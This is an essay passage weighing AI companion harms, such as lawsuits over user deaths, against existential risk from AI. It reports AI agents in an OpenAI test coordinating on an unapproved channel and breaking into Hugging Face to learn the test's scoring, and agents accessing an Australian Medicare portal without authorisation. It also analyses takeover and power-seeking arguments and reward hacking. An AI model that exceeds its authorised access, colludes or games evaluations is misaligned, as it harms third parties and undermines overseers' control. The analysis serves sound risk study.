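Many of the newer cases are not about relationships. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for allegedly calling its products safe when they were not. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The accusation closest to Kunze's worry is that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent.

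The private lawsuits are just as varied. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among eight of the coordinated cases. Only two of those who died were under 18. The others were 23, 26 and 48, so age limits would not have covered them. Hindustan Times describes a suit by a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She argues that ChatGPT failed to recognise the gunman as a threat, which would be a serious failure but has little to do with companionship.

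Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 aged 15, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges that it became a philosophy mentor to him after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticised death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This is weak evidence, since a long conversation about ancient ethics could easily contain both words that often. The family's far more serious allegation, reported by The San Francisco Focal, is that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

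The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how many people chatbots have harmed, because anyone can file a complaint and it gives only one side's account. James Gates, for example, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 because they thought the evidence was insufficient. His suit may still succeed, since a civil court requires less proof.

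### People who have no reason to sue

By contrast, grateful Kuki users wrote to Kunze about how the chatbot had helped them. One said it had quelled her suicidal thoughts. If she is right, and would have died without it, there is no death to investigate and no grieving family to go to court, so the only record may be her letter to the company.

Companies have an obvious reason to publicise such letters, but Kunze mentioned them in an essay calling for strict regulation of companions. Because the letters weaken her argument, she is more likely to have reported them fairly. Still, the people who wrote them, like the Raines, can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who felt calmer after talking to Kuki might have felt calmer by morning anyway, or rung a friend.

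Comparing the number of lawsuits, 33, with the number of letters would be meaningless. The number of lawsuits depends on how many families hear about a law firm, whether the chat logs survive, and whether a court seems receptive. It nearly tripled between February and December 2026, but that doesn't mean the number of deaths did.

Less serious harms are documented even less often. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post by a Replika user who worried about how the chatbot would manage if its owner could no longer talk to it. The user had stopped talking to it for about a day because of this worry, but did not plan to give it up. The post wouldn't support a lawsuit, but it may describe a more typical problem than any of the lawsuits do. Knox and colleagues regard the reported suicides as the most visible part of a wider range of harms. There may well be such a range, but we can't infer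 its extent from the suicides.

### Agents that broke into a real company

People who worry about losing control of AI can also cite real events, though they had fewer to cite in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said at the time that a small number of studies had caught AI systems misleading the people who tested them, but that this evidence came mainly from laboratories. It described agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as working largely in controlled environments.

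Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had authorised the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

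METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The break-in does not prove that the agents wanted power, but it does show that agents pursuing a narrow, ordinary goal can commit what would be a serious crime if people did it.

The agents did limited harm. They violated another company's security, and people there had to deal with the attack, but nobody died. People were still able to intervene. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

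Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay mattered little because the agents were targeting a scoring system. A similar delay would matter much more if agents were copying themselves to other computers or damaging a power grid.

This also shouldn't be counted as 700 separate incidents, because the agents were in contact during a single test and could influence one another. Researchers can't use the figure of 700 out of 1,200 as the chance that an agent doing office work will attack somebody. They would need to know how many agents run in similar conditions without causing trouble, and companies have little reason to publicise uneventful tests.

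In another incident in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope by accessing an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. Health systems hold information that people may not share even with their families, so unauthorised access is serious in itself. But accessing a portal is different from copying or changing patients' records, and both fall far short of a permanent loss of human control.

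### Disputed causes and missing catastrophes

The basic facts of the Hugging Face incident are better established than those of Raine. OpenAI accepts that its agents were probably responsible, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite the company's own admissions in their suits. Iowa has also brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. However, the outcome that people fear from such agents has not happened, while the death in Raine certainly did, although OpenAI contests its cause.

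The break-in showed that agents can do things they were not told to do, and not only in artificial experiments. Someone who already expected agents to cheat on tests, but doubts that cheating leads to catastrophe, has less reason to change their mind. To take control permanently, agents would also have to survive determined attempts to shut them down and gain so much power that people could never take it back, and the Hugging Face agents did neither.

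After the companion cases, anyone who thought chatbots were too obviously artificial to influence a teenager's most important decisions should be much less sure, even though no court has ruled on what caused Sewell's or Adam's death. The cases give much less reason to reconsider to people who already accepted that a few vulnerable users are in danger but doubt that chatbots weaken most people's friendships. The trials and surveys address that doubt far more directly.

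The danger to some young or distressed users can therefore fairly be called immediate. Parents and companies shouldn't wait for a verdict before acting, because the precautions are fairly easy to take and a death is irreversible. But the priority claim is about harm to relationships, and the deaths only partly support calling that harm immediate. The alleged cause in Raine involves a boy's relationship with his parents, while in several other cases it involves delusions, bad information or a missed warning.

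Unauthorized action by AI agents is less speculative than it was, but the claim that such agents will one day cause a catastrophe is still speculative. More incidents of the same size could show that companies are careless or that agents are getting better at breaking into systems, but not whether people will keep regaining control as agents become more capable, since people would have regained control after each of those incidents.

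The two labels can also lead readers to compare unevenly, setting the harm companions are doing now against the harm agents might do later. The companion cases look worse on harm so far, because they involve children's deaths and the known agent incidents don't. If future harm counts as well, the claim that a generation will never learn to be friends is also a forecast, and lawsuits can't establish it.

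## Arguments and forecasts for existential risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive existential risks come from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI system, while accumulative ones come from many smaller harms that together weaken society until it can't recover. AI companions have little to do with a sudden takeover, but they could plausibly contribute to a slow decline.

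### How a takeover could happen

The usual argument for a takeover has four steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act in the world better than people can.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems try to gain it and to avoid being switched off.
4. People fail to correct this in time, and lose control for good.

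In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines Joe Carlsmith's longer version of the argument. Carlsmith adds that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look good enough to use.

AI could become this capable quickly if it took over AI research, because each generation of systems could help build the next. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also work among people who expect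 fast progress, so it is hard to know which group's judgement is better.

Goals could diverge because developers don't write them directly. They reward behaviour during training, and a system can earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes. The reward was badly chosen, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes. Another agent had a sensible reward but learned the wrong lesson from it. It learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

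The third step depends on what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Whether a system is trying to cure cancer or sell shoes, it would do better with more money and computers, and it couldn't continue after someone had switched it off.

People normally fix a machine that misbehaves. They might fail to fix an AI system if it hid its goals until it was hard to stop, if they had come to depend on it, or if they noticed the problem too late, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

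### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad accepts that power is useful. He objects that the argument needs a much stronger claim, and he separates three that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents will seek power.
- Many agents will seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

Only the last claim implies a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Power could likewise be useful to an AI system that wouldn't disempower humanity to get it.

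A defender can reply that an AI system may not share Thorstad's scruples, but he points out that a system can have slightly wrong goals and still be harmless, for example if it cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that this other goal outweighed everything. The agents with the bucket and the keys were very simple, and Thorstad doubts that their mistakes reveal much about systems that understand human instructions.

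He tested this on GPT-4o with a scenario adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told the model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, which the tomato agent could not. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task with an opportunity to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have explained, if asked, why breaking into a company is wrong, just as people can explain why lying is wrong and still lie.

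Defenders can also question whether "many agents" have to seek total power. Few people try to become dictators, but some have succeeded, and one sufficiently capable AI system might be enough. People might have no way to stop a system that was far ahead of everything else, but if many systems had similar abilities, people could use some of them to contain the one that went wrong.

### A theorem about staying switched on

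*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) tried to support the third step with mathematics. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step. The power of a state *s* is then

Power(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* by acting perfectly. R is the reward for being in *s* now, which doesn't count as power because the agent already has it. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might turn out to have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent is powerful, in this sense, if it is well placed to achieve whatever goal it has.

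The paper proves that states with more options have at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room where it will choose outcome A or outcome B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to "off", A and B in six ways, and switching off is best in only two of them. If the room had 99 outcomes and every reward was different, switching off would be best in one of every hundred assignments. An agent that is off has only one future, so most assignments of rewards favour staying on.

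Thorstad thinks this counting is very little evidence of what a real system would do, because developers don't assign rewards at random. He uses himself as an example, saying he would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, there would be many more ways to shuffle his values so that he prefers a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

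He also modifies the example by replacing "off" with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so the theorem now favours going there. If the theorem predicts how AI systems behave, people could make them safe by offering them a large enough Dreamland. Otherwise, it gives little reason to expect them to resist being switched off.

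These objections work well against the theorem, but the argument for a takeover doesn't depend on goals being random. An agent that developers train to finish long tasks may learn to avoid interruptions because an interrupted task earns no reward. Researchers can check whether agents learn this and whether further training removes it. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power. His work should make anyone who thought a takeover almost inevitable less confident, but it doesn't show that the chance is negligible.

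### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has run some of the largest surveys of what AI researchers expect to happen. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. The group received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

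For the main question about catastrophe, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

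In the 2023 survey, the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median has since doubled, while the mean has risen by only about two percentage points. The doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, because people like to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds.

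With a 10% response rate, the people who replied may differ from those who didn't, for example because worried researchers were keener to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their work. These biases could push the answers in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are.

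The wording is also open to criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way encourages the fear that the survey is supposed to measure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to critics of the surveys by arguing that people underestimate how sound the method is because of misunderstandings. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects a permanent dictatorship built on AI surveillance could answer 30% without expecting human extinction.

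More of the same researchers were seriously concerned about less extreme dangers. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can consistently believe that extinction is possible and worry more about deepfakes, but it would be odd to rank a 10% chance of losing everything below them. Some respondents may not have thought hard about the number they gave.

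Their answers about dates give another reason to doubt the precision of such numbers. AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when it would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations.

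### Forecasters with a record

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also questions superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually well in past tournaments. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI asked about human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing it, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from both groups ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Participants debated one another for months but hardly changed their minds.

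| Group | When asked | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (FRI) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (FRI) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

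Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years. They did badly on some of the tournament's questions about AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but they could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

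By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters no longer expect slow progress, so if they still think extinction is very unlikely, their reasons must mainly concern what capable AI would do or whether people could stop it.

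### Why a 10% chance is a judgement

Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against a record of outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a few hundred days, anyone can see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. The extinction figures are people's judgments of how likely extinction is, made after weighing arguments like the one about power.

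Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how sensitive such a figure can be. He estimated the chance of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimates give a total of about 5%. Someone who put the two premises he rated at 40% at 70% instead, and agreed with him on the rest, would get about 16%. No existing data could show whose estimates were better. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

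Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public with a college degree how likely humanity was to go extinct from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of other rare events. Experts may be less easily swayed, but they also have no past human extinctions to learn from.

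Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a question very similar to AI Impacts'. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at roughly half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10%. The organisation that interviewed them found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

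In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton says of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and then that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems reasonable. Those remarks are compatible if he means that 10% expresses his uncertainty. But when several experts give 10%, they may be repeating a familiar number rather than reaching it independently.

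*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The models' answers shouldn't count as 241 more expert opinions, because the models were trained on much of the same writing, including articles about earlier surveys. Human experts also read each other's work, but they can learn from systems they have built too.

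The forecasts are still useful because they show that many people who understand the technology don't consider the risk negligible. Sceptics have no better method for establishing that the risk is tiny. But anyone who uses 10% in a calculation should repeat it with 0.4% and 30%.

### Losing influence slowly

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative route to existential catastrophe that doesn't require a power-seeking AI system. On this route, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption could wear down institutions and people's trust in them. Society might survive each of these alone, but after years of all of them, a shock it would once have withstood could cause a collapse from which it never recovers.

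*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, gives a more detailed account of how people could lose control without a collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of them content. Ideas spread through people, who can reject the ones that make them miserable.

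If AI supplies the labour, fights the wars and produces most of what people read and watch, institutions will need human cooperation less. They could grow richer and more efficient while responding less to what people want. Losses in one area would also make it harder to recover in another. Workers who had lost their bargaining power might turn to politics but find that politicians now listened mostly to the owners of AI systems.

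In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI, and that "we are handing over more and more power to it". Each decision may be sensible on its own, because an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, and a company that keeps expensive staff could lose to one that replaces them with AI.

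States that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since governments that don't need their citizens' taxes often give those citizens little say. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people should protect their influence before AI replaces their work.

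A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond. They could tax AI companies, reserve some decisions for humans, or use AI to understand and defend their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people need influence to do any of this, and they would be losing it. Whether they respond early enough is a political question, and there is even less evidence on it than on how AI agents behave.

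### Where companions come in

AI companions could contribute to this slow route by making AI systems harder to withdraw, influencing what people believe, and weakening the relationships people rely on to organise.

The protests over GPT-4o are the best evidence that attachment makes a system harder to withdraw. When OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, many of the users who complained said they had lost a friend or a partner, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Nobody had shown that keeping GPT-4o available could cause a catastrophe, but users might protest just as strongly if a dangerous model were withdrawn. They would have little reason to believe the company's warnings if the model had always seemed kind to them.

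However, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. By the company's count, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but they only delayed the withdrawal by about six months. The company might have delayed it partly because subscribers simply preferred the older model's writing. A government that wanted to shut down a dangerous system would probably face stronger resistance from businesses that relied on it than from people who loved it.

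A companion could influence people's beliefs because they tell it things they tell nobody else, and its replies are private. If hundreds of millions of people confide in a few models, a company could change what all of them hear with one update, and a government could pressure the company to do so. Portfolio reports that 77% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey thought large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern. Hinton warns that AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people".

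The experiments on companions provide little support for anything this dramatic. Flattering chatbots made Ibrahim's participants slightly less satisfied with their friends, which is very different from changing how they vote. Flattery also tends to confirm what each user already thinks, so a flattering chatbot might make people more stubborn in their different opinions. A manipulator who wanted everyone to hold the same opinion would have to make the chatbot less flattering.

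Companions could weaken collective action if they displaced friends, colleagues and neighbours. People usually join a strike or protest because someone they trust asks them to, and a population that confides only in chatbots might be easier to ignore. Fréget's participants ate more dinners alone, but Folk and Dunn found no sign that chatbot use later reduced people's broader sense of social connection. The GPT-4o protests also fit this argument poorly, because people attached to a chatbot found one another and put pressure on a large company.

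AI companions seem more likely to add to gradual disempowerment than to cause it. If AI took over most paid work, workers would lose their bargaining power whether or not they had AI companions. Someone who wanted to prevent disempowerment would probably do more good by working on who owns AI, how governments use it and which decisions people keep for themselves than by working on companions.

### The argument about birth rates

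In 2023, members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use limited resources to do as much good as possible, debated a more specific argument about companions. It holds that AI partners will lower birth rates:

1. AI partners will soon become far more appealing, with realistic faces and voices, long memories and personalities that users choose.
2. Young men who struggle to find a girlfriend will try one and stop looking.
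3. When some of them return to dating, real women will seem disappointing, and many will go back to their AI partners.
4. Fewer people will therefore form lasting relationships and have children.

The prediction about technology was broadly right, since companions can now hold voice calls and remember past conversations. But that doesn't mean people will prefer them. In Kirk's trial, the warmest chatbot put some people off, and even the appealing ones became less engaging over a month.

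The claim that young men will stop looking for a partner has much less support. Romantic chat was rare in Elon University's survey, though it is probably more common among young men. Replika has said that 42% of its users are in a relationship or married, so an AI partner doesn't always replace a human one. Some of the single users would otherwise have spent their evenings gaming or watching pornography. To test this claim, researchers would have to randomly assign single people to use an AI partner and count how many dates they went on. None of the trials of companions or assistants described so far did this.

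Ibrahim's results give some support to the idea that people compare unfavorably with chatbots, but the effect was small and concerned social interactions in general rather than dating. The young man in the argument is also invented. He feels burned out for six months after leaving his AI girlfriend and then spends years failing to meet anyone he likes. Someone could just as easily imagine a shy man who gains confidence from a chatbot and asks out a colleague.

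Even if many men gave up dating, the effect on births might be modest. Suppose 10% of men in a country permanently stopped dating, and women there would otherwise have had an average of 1.6 children. Some of the women who might have married those men would have children with somebody else. If none did, and births fell by a tenth, the average would drop to 1.44. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.75 in 2024, and AI partners had contributed little to its decline.

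A low birth rate could cause serious problems, such as too few workers to support the old, but it would take a very long time to cause extinction. If women everywhere had an average of 1.44 children, each generation would be nearly a third smaller than the last, and the population would take more than 150 years to fall from eight billion to one billion. People would have a long time to change course. Groups that kept having larger families would also make up a growing share of the population, which could eventually reverse the decline.

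Supporters of the argument want to stop most people under 30 from starting to use AI partners until companies have shown in long trials that the products are safe. Critics object that governments shouldn't restrict people's love lives to raise the birth rate, since people have used similar reasoning to condemn gay relationships. A supporter can reply that the young man himself wants children and that his AI partner prevents him from having them. This is a better reason for concern, but it is about what happens to him and would matter just as much if the birth rate were rising.

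### When every harm is existential

If companions count as an existential risk because they might weaken society, then so might gambling, bad schools and long commutes. Each can harm relationships, and each could contribute to collapse in some scenario. The term would no longer help distinguish threats to humanity's survival from the many other things that make life worse.

Someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's distinction can answer that the existential risk comes from the combination of harms, and that one harm may matter as part of it without being an existential risk by itself. No single coal power station causes dangerous climate change, but it would be foolish to ignore them all because each one's contribution is small. However, engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide a power station emits and climate scientists can estimate the warming it causes, while nobody can yet estimate how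 a million companion users affect the chance that a society collapses.

A defender who wants to include a harm should therefore be able to explain how it would combine with others, why people couldn't reverse it, and roughly how much safer the world would be without it. There are plausible accounts of how the harm from companions might combine with other harms. There is much less reason to think that people couldn't reverse it, since Zhao's participants were seeing more of other people within two weeks of giving up AI. As for the size of the effect, AI Impacts has asked more than a thousand researchers how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment is, but its question doesn't separate out the risk from companions.

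## Whether concern about one risk crowds out the other

People who doubt that AI companions could contribute to a catastrophe may still think talk of catastrophe hurts companion users by drawing attention and money away from them. In 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, critics made the same argument about AI's present harms in general.

The best-known version of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (June 2023). As summarised in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argues that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to build one, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. It also argues that these stories let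 a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about AI's risks, and it compares the effect to a magician's sleight of hand. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price objects that many of the people giving the warnings are leading scientists, and calls it close to reckless for an influential journal to dismiss them as fearmongers.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make an argument similar to Nature's in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse companies of using junk research about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators. A group of ethicists later argued that predictions of disaster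 also distract people from AI's benefits, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

Hanna and Bender don't mention friendship, marriage or loneliness. Someone who uses their argument to support the priority claim has to add harm to relationships to the list of harms, and it is less well documented than most of the others. For example, a man jailed overnight because of faulty facial recognition can prove what happened to him. A campaigner against facial recognition could therefore accuse Kunze of distracting people too.

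Like the priority claim, the argument depends on how likely and how preventable extinction is. Drawing attention away from AI companions' harm to relationships is a very good thing if the risk of extinction is serious and people can reduce it, but a nuisance if the risk is negligible.

### How talk of extinction might distract people

Swoboda and colleagues tried to spell out how the distraction would work. They reconstruct the critics' argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

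- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

For each one, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, since it could have made both investors keener and other people more frightened. Executives are also prominent in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they have usually played the dangers down.

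Politicians also continued to address present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover may consider useless. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may not see him as neutral.

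Their examples are easy to check, but they show only that politicians continued to give present harms some attention. Those harms might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Finding out requires comparing people who have heard the warnings with similar people who haven't.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made this comparison with 10,800 people, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with the opening text of the articles. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another's as a cause of immediate problems, and the third's as a source of benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines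 would differ in content but not in writing quality.

| Study | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | All three |

For "capability", participants rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After Study 1, the researchers realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 used all three questions to check whether the earlier results held up.

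The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, though the increase in Study 3 was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

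One result does fit the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the same correction this drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in Study 3 and estimated a rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Study 2. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few odd results are likely by chance.

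In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally large in impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. But likelihood is not quite the same as worry, since someone may think a burglary is far more likely than a fire and still worry more about the fire.

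The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that more fear of one danger leaves less for the others. Some well-informed people had held this view. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, praised the study and admitted that he had been wrong to think concern about one risk distracts from others, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

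### What the headlines could not test

Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not budgets or legislation. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas editors and senators have to choose between topics such as runaway agents and AI companions for limited front-page space and hearing time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

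Researchers could test more directly whether one concern crowds out the other by making people trade them off. For example, they could show people headlines about extinction from AI and then ask them to divide $100 between a charity that studies AI companions and one that works on controlling AI agents.

The present harms in these experiments were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. The article does not cover relationships or AI companions. The finding may well extend to them, because there is no obvious reason why fear of extinction would reduce concern about loneliness but not about jobs. But many people may see a teenager's chatbot boyfriend as a problem of childhood or mental health rather than of AI, which would make the result for other AI harms less relevant.

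Hoes and Gilardi also tested only one direction. They did not test whether a year of stories about chatbot partners makes voters less interested in the danger of losing control of AI. That question matters to people who want governments to prepare for that danger.

### What people say they fear

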